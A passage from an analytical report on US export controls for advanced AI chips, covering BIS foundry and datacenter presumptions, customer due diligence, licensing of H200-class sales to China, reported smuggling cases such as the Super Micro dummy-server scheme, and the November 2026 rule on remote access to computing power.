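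TSMC was reportedly unwilling to take that risk. According to reports cited by CSIS, TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged in Chinese facilities, even when an approved packager ran the facility. Lin and Harithas advised approved packagers to consider moving the work out of China.

In one passage, BIS wrote that "processing" by an approved packager overcomes the presumption, without mentioning a transistor count. The note does require the attestation, but the looser wording fits BIS's justification for this route, which rests largely on the packager's credibility.

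Authorized designers deserve more doubt because BIS has not examined them before they order. A company in Germany with a hidden Chinese owner could send a foundry a data sheet that understates its chip's performance and answer the customer form falsely. The foundry may catch this, because the form includes questions about mismatched company records and about managers who also work for restricted companies. If the foundry misses it, BIS's main protection is the quarterly report. A chip shipped on 1 May falls in the quarter ending 31 July, and the report is due 30 days later, so BIS may first hear of the customer four months after the shipment.

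BIS may not learn of the chip at all. It requires foundries to report chips that fall under 3A090.a or that they must presume fall under it. A false data sheet would lead the foundry to believe that the chip is in neither group. BIS probably wanted such chips reported, since it listed visibility into "the verification process" as a purpose, but a foundry could read the text as not requiring it.

Lin and Harithas were nonetheless fairly optimistic about the premise, judging that the rule greatly reduced the risk of designers misstating their chips' classification. They doubted that BIS had the staff and systems to enforce it together with the AI Diffusion Rule, and described export controls in general as "not walls, but speed bumps". They advised Chinese designers to use approved packagers outside China, whose attestations BIS accepted until it closed that route in November 2026. Chinese designers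 thus had a legal way to obtain advanced chips for nearly two years, and the count was the only technical check on it.

### Evidence of results

There are no public figures on how many companies have applied for either list, how many BIS has approved or refused, how long decisions take, or how many licences foundries have sought because of the presumption. The published numbers are forecasts, such as the 375 extra licence applications a year. In January 2025 BIS also expected 1,704 more submissions linked to the revised licence exceptions, including requests to join the lists, and estimated that they would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That seems very little for a form of 21 questions with written explanations, let alone an application to join a list. BIS granted the April 2026 extension partly to give itself more time to process applications, which suggests a backlog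 of unknown size.

On 6 August, John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, urging him to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in force. Because the worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, Moolenaar feared that foundries would think they could send advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the due diligence checks. He wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies through Sophgo in this way.

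The letter contains the best public evidence of compliance, but that evidence is thin. Moolenaar wrote that "to our knowledge" TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many in the industry already seemed to treat the licence requirement as binding on foundries. If so, foundries were stricter in practice than BIS's announcement required, and the presumption had more effect before November 2026 than its legal status would lead one to expect. But the committee does not inspect foundries, and Moolenaar made the claim partly to show that confirming the rule would burden nobody.

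Moolenaar also asked BIS to brief the committee's staff by 31 August on any investigations into diversion that resulted from ignoring the rule, and whether it had found any such diversion. No answer is public, nor is any penalty for violating the presumption. The possible $1 billion penalty against TSMC concerns chips it made before the presumption existed.

He had suggested that BIS either issue guidance or write a new rule that would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate licence requirement for foundries and packagers. The November 2026 rule largely follows the second suggestion, but BIS limited the new requirement to 3A090.a chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

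The absence of a second Sophgo case is weak evidence that the presumption works. According to the committee, Sophgo obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024, and they were discovered only when TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor in October 2024. A new scheme could also go unnoticed for a year or more. Even if diversion has fallen, the cause could be TSMC's break with Sophgo or the Commerce Department's order of November 2024, both of which came before foundries had to comply with the presumption. Better evidence would come from further teardowns of Chinese AI processors, if the dies inside could be dated to 2025 or later, or from figures that BIS has so far not published.

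Foundries and small designers may put some of their delays and lost orders on the public record sooner. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments on the November 2026 changes until 19 January 2027.

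## Finding out what a buyer intends

The datacenter presumption no longer applies once a chip has been packaged. Server makers, resellers and datacenter operators then pass the finished chip along, and each has to judge whether its customer is telling the truth. Until November 2026, the controls relied mainly on these judgments in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where sellers generally needed no licence.

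### What BIS means by "knowledge"

Many of BIS's rules apply only if a seller has "knowledge" of some fact, such as a military end use or a plan to reexport. The EAR defines knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition, which dates from 1996, includes both certainty and, as NYU quotes it, "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. A dealer who strongly suspects that a customer will resell to China may well have knowledge under this definition. BIS can infer awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

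The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never attached a number to "high probability". In 2004 it proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a reasonable-person standard, but the older wording stayed in place.

Knowledge in this sense refers to the seller's state of mind, which is a separate question from whether the chips were diverted. A reseller with forged papers may deceive a careful server maker, so that chips are smuggled without the server maker's knowledge. A dealer may also be aware that a customer probably works for an army, even though nobody can later establish what the customer did with the chips. Not every violation requires knowledge. BIS can fine a company that ships an H100 to Shanghai without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake.

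BIS has begun to rely on the wider part of the definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement based on what the exporter had reason to know, and calls this an escalation. In May 2025 BIS announced that AI chips used to train models in China could support weapons programmes and military intelligence. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Notice of “High Probability” Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that BIS can now argue that any company involved in such work should have known about the risk.

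BIS used the same reasoning about Chinese-designed chips that meet the terms of 3A090, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It asserted a "high probability" that somebody had broken the rules in making them, so a company that buys one may be acting with knowledge of a violation. BIS bases this inference entirely on the chip, so the buyer's intentions hardly matter, although it exempted buyers who only want to take the chip apart and measure it.

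### Warning signs and the duty to ask

A seller has no general duty to investigate its customers. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless there is a "red flag", meaning a circumstance that should make the seller suspicious, such as a customer turning down routine installation or a freight forwarder being named as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must ask about it, then look at all the information again. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, usually by applying for a licence.

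Sellers are not allowed to deliberately avoid learning what a buyer intends. BIS calls this self-blinding, and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. BIS would usually treat such a policy as making a violation worse.

One of the oldest warning signs is a product that does not fit the buyer's business. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. This test works well for lasers, but a seller learns less from it the more uses a product has. It is a poor test for graphics processors because a bank, a university, a film studio and a hospital can all give believable reasons for wanting them.

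BIS tried to supply better warning signs for this trade in its May 2025 *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 of them and seven steps that sellers should take with new customers. Few of the signs concern what the buyer will compute. They cover whether the company existed or bought such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, whether its address is a home, whether the installation site is known, and whether its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

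The warning signs should expose a hastily created front company. They will also flag many honest companies, because the commercial AI boom began only weeks after the controls did, and a company founded in 2023 to rent out GPUs could not have bought any in 2021.

BIS also recommended asking the buyer for a signed end-user certification that names everyone involved in the deal, states the intended use, and promises not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended that the seller get a second statement from the datacenter, confirming that the end user may operate there and that the building has the power, cooling and space for the servers. BIS called site visits by the supplier or an independent auditor a best practice.

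These steps are advice, and a seller does not break the law merely by skipping one. But a seller who skipped them all would struggle to persuade BIS that it was unaware of an obvious risk.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 a server maker in Taiwan receives an order from a reseller in Singapore for 100 servers, each with eight H100s. The reseller says it is buying them for a datacenter operator there.

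The reseller was founded in March 2023, which is a warning sign, so the server maker asks for its business licence, its owners, the operator's name and the address where the servers will be installed. If the owners had included a company in Shanghai, the server maker would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. The reseller names two Singaporean owners and signs the certification. If those two are fronts for someone else, the server maker will not find that out from a company register.

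Next comes the datacenter. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the order needs:

100 × 10.2 = 1,020 kilowatts

The servers would draw about one megawatt before cooling. The operator states that its tenant has leased space with 1.5 megawatts. This is the most useful answer so far, because the server maker can check it by reading the lease or visiting the site. An operator with 300 kilowatts could not run the servers, and the server maker would have to ask where they were going. BIS advises extra scrutiny of datacenters that can power more than 10 megawatts of such servers, which is about 980 servers, or 7,800 chips, at this rate.

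The server maker ships the order. Three months later an inspector, either an auditor for the server maker or a BIS officer, walks through the hall, compares the serial numbers with the invoice, and finds that all 100 match.

By now the server maker has good evidence that the reseller is a real company, that the hall can run the machines and that the machines were in it on one particular day. It has only the buyer's word about what happens after that. The reseller could send the servers to China the next week. The operator could also keep every server in place and rent them to a laboratory in Shenzhen, which at the time generally needed no licence. BIS changed that in November 2026 with a rule that has its own definition of what a datacenter operator knows about its customers.

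### Licences for H200-class chips

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced the question of intent more directly, because it had decided to consider sales of some chips to buyers inside China. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is closer to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

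BIS and other agencies now decide these applications case by case if the exporter certifies a series of facts. The change covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments that start abroad and for Chinese companies in third countries, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review.

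A laboratory tests the chips while they are there. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that each chip's TPP, memory speed, memory size and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated. Although BIS requires a review of "every shipment", the laboratory may test a sample that it chooses itself. BIS set no sample size, and the size matters. If 1 per cent of a large batch were faster chips, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time:

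0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A sample of 300 would miss them about 5 per cent of the time. This is still probably the most reliable check in the rule, but it tests something that was barely in doubt, since Nvidia has little reason to pass off a faster, more expensive chip as an H200.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes. It must provide descriptions of the buyer's procedures for screening customers and the site's physical security, along with a list of expected remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer models trained on the chips to anyone BIS has not been told about.

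Nearly all of the information about a buyer's intentions comes from the buyer. A Chinese cloud company describes how it will prevent the army from using its machines, Nvidia sends the description to BIS, and BIS decides whether to believe it. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant statements by whatever methods it judges appropriate, but BIS officers cannot enter a datacenter in China without the Chinese government's agreement.

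The last main condition caps exports of a chip model to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, buyers in China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. Anyone with the sales records can check the cap. It works even if buyers lie about their plans, because it limits how much computing power could reach the wrong users when BIS misjudges them.

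According to CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story*, the government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by early 2026.

The various checks examine quite different things:

| Check | What it examines | Main source of the evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test before export | The chip | Independent American laboratory | The sample is too small |
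| 50 per cent cap | The quantity sold | Seller's records | Sales records are wrong |
| Ownership and company history | The buyer | Public registers, the buyer | A front company hides the owner |
| End-user certification | The buyer's stated intent | The buyer | The buyer lies or changes its mind |
| Datacenter statement | The building | The operator | The building is real but the servers leave it |
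| Post-shipment visit | The equipment's location that day | Inspector | Decoys, or a move after the visit |

### Decoy servers

A case that became public in March 2026 severely tests the lower half of that table. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American company Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Scannell (2026) describes the indictment in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. The account below is the prosecutors' version.

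A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as though for its own use, and its executives gave the manufacturer false documents. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Rows of "dummy" servers in a rented warehouse were meant to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Surveillance cameras filmed people loosening labels and serial-number stickers with hair dryers and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Once, a contractor gave photographs and video of the staged equipment to an auditor who was elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer had paid for.

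Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the scheme used thousands of dummies and had made roughly $2.5 billion in sales since 2024. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, which said the men had violated its policies and that it was cooperating.

If the account is right, the buyer had passed every check that BIS recommends, with a name, papers, premises and an audit after delivery. The auditors seem to have treated a sticker as proof of what was in the box. The dummies did not work, so switching on a handful of servers and reading the identification numbers from the chips would have exposed them. This would add little to the cost of an audit, but it would not help if the auditor never visited.

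The case also undermines the assumption behind customer checks that the seller wants to catch a dishonest buyer. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for exports of AI servers to China. The accused on the seller's side include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

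Singapore's prosecutors are trying to prove something close to what BIS means by knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that they brought 41 charges against a man who held senior posts at two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International. They allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were connected with a crime by Aperia, which they had charged separately. Five people and six companies now face charges in that case.

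### Megaspeed

A buyer's intentions can remain unclear long after officials have looked into them, as with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. Some analysts estimate that it has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips.

Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports a joint statement of November 2026 in which the US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed the outline of their investigation. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list, and BIS officers, working with Singapore's police, inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments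 announced no charges.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, three of its affiliates and three other companies to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse any licence to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not assert that any diversion had happened.

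The rest is alleged or still disputed. A report in October 2025 accused Megaspeed of helping move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

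Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the company's hardware had left the country. But his trade ministry said its visits to the datacenters were routine monitoring and did not mean a company "has been cleared", according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry was still working with customs officials to learn whether Speedmatrix had reexported anything.

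Seventeen months passed between the June 2025 inspection and the listing, and the public still cannot tell where the chips are. The inspection may have produced evidence that the departments are holding back for a trial, or it may have been inconclusive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* offers another explanation for the delay, from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They say that BIS staff had to route their requests to Nvidia through the head of the agency or get his approval, and that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause in late 2025. BIS replied that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

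Megaspeed's lawyers could settle that much by counting all the machines and comparing them with Nvidia's sales records, but this would not show who had been using the machines.

The listing's reach is also disputed. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS answered that exporting any advanced AI chip, wherever it was made, to Megaspeed is now unlawful.

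### How many chips got through

Several groups have estimated how many chips smugglers took to China. They usually start with the known cases. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains that indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum for the estimate. Researchers then have to estimate how much smuggling they have not seen.

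The estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling assumed to stay hidden. The true total is twice the known total if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the known total if 90 per cent does. The same cases can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of five, and researchers have no direct evidence of which share is right.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This can be consistent with the figure Tavenner cites, because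 some of the smuggled chips are newer and more powerful than an H100.

At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,300 servers, containing 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If all of them reached China, this one scheme would account for 9 to 15 per cent of the 450,000. A few more schemes of that size would bring the total into the hundreds of thousands, so an estimate in that range is plausible but not confirmed.

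Some chips may also have reached Chinese companies without any smuggling. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence. BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), but did not require datacenters to stop using chips they had already received. The number of chips that reached them this way is unknown, and an estimate based on Nvidia hardware seen in Chinese hands could easily count these chips as contraband.

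### BIS's inspectors

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and its own checks abroad. For those checks, it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed overseas in 2025, and the Center for a New American Security reported that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's territory included all three countries where Megaspeed operates, and also the warehouse full of dummies if it was in the buyer's country.

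BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. The total includes visits before and after shipment and covers every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It does not show how many checks concerned AI chips. Officers on temporary trips and embassy staff carry out some of the checks. Congress has since raised the agency's budget from $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million in 2026, but recruiting and training officers takes time, and the new money has to pay for much besides inspections.

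Prosecutors have done more with these resources than one might expect from the numbers. The Justice and Commerce departments had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods among the cases, as well as an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Charges are evidence that BIS can detect schemes, including some very large ones, but they don't show much about what share it detects. Most charges also come long after the chips have arrived.

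### The supercomputer checks of 1998

Congress once tried to solve this problem by having everything inspected. In the 1990s the worry was that American computers could help design nuclear weapons, and the rules relied heavily on the buyer's purpose. From 1996, exporters to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, needed a licence to sell military buyers computers rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. They could sell civilian buyers computers rated up to 7,000 million without a licence. Exporters decided whether a buyer was military or civilian.

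In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, when it had reason to believe they would be used for weapons work. It paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress had already passed a law in late 1997 requiring exporters to tell the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 to those countries. Other agencies then had ten days to object. The department also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 1999 that the department had completed only about a quarter of the visits due in the first year. Many of the missed visits were in China, which restricted access.

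The GAO's report of January 2004 looked more widely at controlled civilian goods with military uses. Between 2000 and 2002 the department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and made post-shipment checks on 428 of them, about 6 per cent. The auditors were as concerned about the quality of the checks as about their number. Officials often did not check whether buyers were keeping to their licence conditions, and many lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers did not know the conditions. China still limited access for checks, and a bad result did not stop a company from getting another licence.

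Inspectors at the time could recognise a large computer, but most lacked the skills to tell whether a physicist was using it to model weather or design warheads. A datacenter poses the same difficulty today, with thousands of processors in place of one machine. Electronic checks on a chip's location may relieve inspectors of some of the counting, but inspectors would still have to judge what the chips are being used for.

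The 1997 limit also soon became outdated. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the level at which exporters had to give notice, and by 2002 it was 190,000, 95 times the original.

China agreed to a broader arrangement for visits in April 2004, but its government can still delay them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers more cautious. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose access to American chips because BIS could not check how it was using them.

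## The 2026 rule on who uses a datacenter's computing power

Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence for the operator in the Singapore example to rent its 100 servers to a laboratory in Shenzhen. In the autumn of 2025 it could have done so without one, while keeping every server in its hall and passing every inspection. The datacenter designation depends on what a maker designed and marketed a chip for, which normally stays the same after the sale. The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on who uses the chip's computing power and how much of it they use, so an operator that needs no licence in December may need one in January because it has signed a new tenant.

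### What triggers the requirement

The section covers the chips in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers in 4A090, other listed equipment that contains such chips, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that any of these is going to a datacenter that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Knows" has its usual broad meaning. The datacenter can be in any foreign country, even a close ally such as Germany. BIS reviews applications case by case. National Law Review notes that no licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise.

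Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Using the more exact TPP of 15,832 per chip, National Law Review puts the number of chips needed to exceed the limit at 758, or 95 eight-chip servers. The Singapore operator's 100 servers have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so it would need a licence to rent all of them to the Shenzhen laboratory, but not to rent it 90. A group of 95 servers draws about a tenth of the 10 megawatts above which BIS had advised extra scrutiny. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the computing power of those 95 servers in a year without a licence.

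The table applies the same sum to other Nvidia chips, using the TPP figures given earlier for the graphics cards and the L4.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6,186 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | Does not count |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 2,570 | Does not count |

The last two cards are outside 3A090, and so is the RTX Pro 5500 as long as it qualifies as a workstation card. An operator in Malaysia could therefore rent 5,000 of them to a Chinese company, with a combined TPP of nearly 24 million, and section 744.24 would not apply. Which chips the control on use covers still depends on how the maker designs and markets them.

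TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. The law firms that have summarised the rule mention no minimum period, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon appears to exceed the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it.

### Linked datacenters

An operator cannot stay under the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the access provided across "linked data centers". These are sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital. According to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, common ownership is not enough to link two sites. It depends on how the network is built and whether the operator can really schedule work across them.

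Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Each operator provides a TPP of about 11 million, which is under the limit, but the company has about 55 million in total. Having the chips at separate sites would make it harder to train one very large model, but would interfere much less with answering users' questions, since the company could send each question to whichever site was free. Sharing a workload this way might make the sites "linked", but the company would have created the link with its own software, and the operators might not know about it.

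AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers from D:5 countries and Macau together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same datacenter, each has access to a TPP of 1.58 million, and together they have 15.8 million. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm Katten, describes the limit as applying to a single company and advises operators to track each customer group. But BIS's own summary refers to supplying "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would apply the limit to the combined total.

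### Changes after the chips are installed

If a datacenter starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of end use as a transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator must get a licence, whether or not the operator took part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell their customers about this requirement in writing, which makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it didn't know.

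The rule also applies to chips in foreign-made servers. Foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content normally fall outside the EAR, but a reexporter that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that allowance.

Datacenters that supplied "significant" computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. AnJie Broad calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027, and an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP.

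### The evidence BIS expects

Under Note 3 to the section, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the datacenter's checks on its customers and be able to produce it. The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If a datacenter refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

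This resembles the datacenter presumption because BIS decides in advance what to conclude when evidence is missing. But a foundry can overcome its presumption with a transistor count that it can work out itself, while a server maker must rely on a file that the datacenter compiled about other companies, partly from what those companies said about themselves. The presumption will probably work against operators that keep no records or refuse to show them. An operator with a complete but false file would pass, and so would an honest operator whose tenant successfully hid who owns it.

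The ownership question is also broader than the licence requirement. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A start-up might have its real headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but a controlling investor in Beijing. The datacenter's checks should reveal the investor, but the wording of the licence requirement does not seem to cover the start-up, because it is not headquartered in China and has no Chinese parent. Holland & Knight think the note extends "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering any company that persons in the countries it targets own or control. AnJie Broad says, in effect, that a Chinese founder or minority shareholder does not bring a company under the rule.

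Operators may also have to look beyond their own tenants. BIS explained that it counts access given to a customer outside the restricted group if that customer trains models for a company in the group, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. Read literally, this could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells the finished model to a bank in Shanghai. The operator would need to know about the developer's sales as well as its ownership, and customers often keep such information confidential.

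### Recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that a datacenter provides only for "commercial recommender systems", because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. Shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show each user. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

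The exemption raises the problem of mixed uses in its purest form, because the chips are identical. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to rank videos for its European users. Traffic falls at night, and the company uses the idle chips to train a language model. Neither the number of chips nor their location, owner or tenant has changed, but the company has lost the exemption. (A datacenter in Johor would raise the same question, but the supplier would also need a licence to send the chips to Malaysia at all.)

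The boundary is also unclear within the software. Many companies use a language model to turn a product's description into a list of numbers, which the recommender then compares with a customer's past purchases. The language model writes nothing, so the system may still qualify for the exemption, but it would not if the same model also wrote the product descriptions. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the exemption excludes any system that incorporates generative models.

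Some newer recommenders predict the next video a user will watch much as a language model predicts the next word. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, introduced one called OneRec in 2025. It outputs a list of existing videos, so it seems to fit the definition, though it works much like the systems BIS wanted to exclude.

A supplier that relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS. According to AnJie Broad, it contains:

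- the names of the companies from D:5 countries or Macau that receive the computing power
- the total TPP provided to or for them
- due diligence material showing that they use the access only for recommender systems

BIS can check the names against company registers and the TPP against an inventory of the chips. A claim of exclusive use is much harder to support, because the supplier that files the report does not run the datacenter, and the operator may not be able to see what its tenant computes. The supplier is likely to file a contract and a statement from the tenant, which make a false claim easier to punish but do little to help BIS discover one. The supplier also files around the time of sale, and the tenant can change its software afterwards.

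The policy has a weakness even when reports are honest. A company that runs its recommender abroad can use its chips in China for language models instead, which has much the same effect on its total computing power as renting the foreign chips for language models. The argument for the exemption is that recommenders are a very large and ordinary business, and a ban on serving them abroad would hurt datacenters and retailers without directly denying anyone a language model. BIS seems to have accepted the substitution as a drawback of the exemption.

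It is unclear whether the exemption lasts beyond the 90 days. Katten found a statement in the rule's introduction that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which contradicts the exemption. The text of the regulation would normally prevail over the introduction, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

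### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Suppliers need a licence to send even a single covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it and for whatever purpose. BIS considers the effect on national security, how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. The designation again decides which chips are covered, so an L4 needs a licence for Malaysia but an RTX 4070 Ti, which has the same die, does not.

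No licence is needed under this requirement if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient named in the shipping documents) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must then report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the first reports were due on 1 December.

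These facts are easier to verify than a buyer's intentions, and the reports will give BIS a running list of chips and owners in the five countries, but they won't show who rents the chips. Section 744.24 has no exemption for American operators, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, so an American cloud company that can bring H100s into Malaysia without a licence still needs one to supply a Chinese customer with computing power above the limit.

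BIS kept the separate terms that it gave the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. The table compares the reviews that different shipments face.

| Shipment of covered chips | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| To a datacenter anywhere abroad that supplies D:5 or Macau companies above the limit | Yes, except for recommender systems | Case by case |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the American exclusion applies | Case by case |
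| To the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and all end users | Presumption of approval |
| To other D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes, except for A:5 and A:6 countries | Presumption of approval |
| To a D:5 country or Macau, or a company headquartered there | Yes | Presumption of denial, or case by case for H200-class chips going to China or Macau |

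An approved Emirati company gets easier access to chips but no exemption from section 744.24, which applies in every foreign country.

### The dispute over "for an entity"

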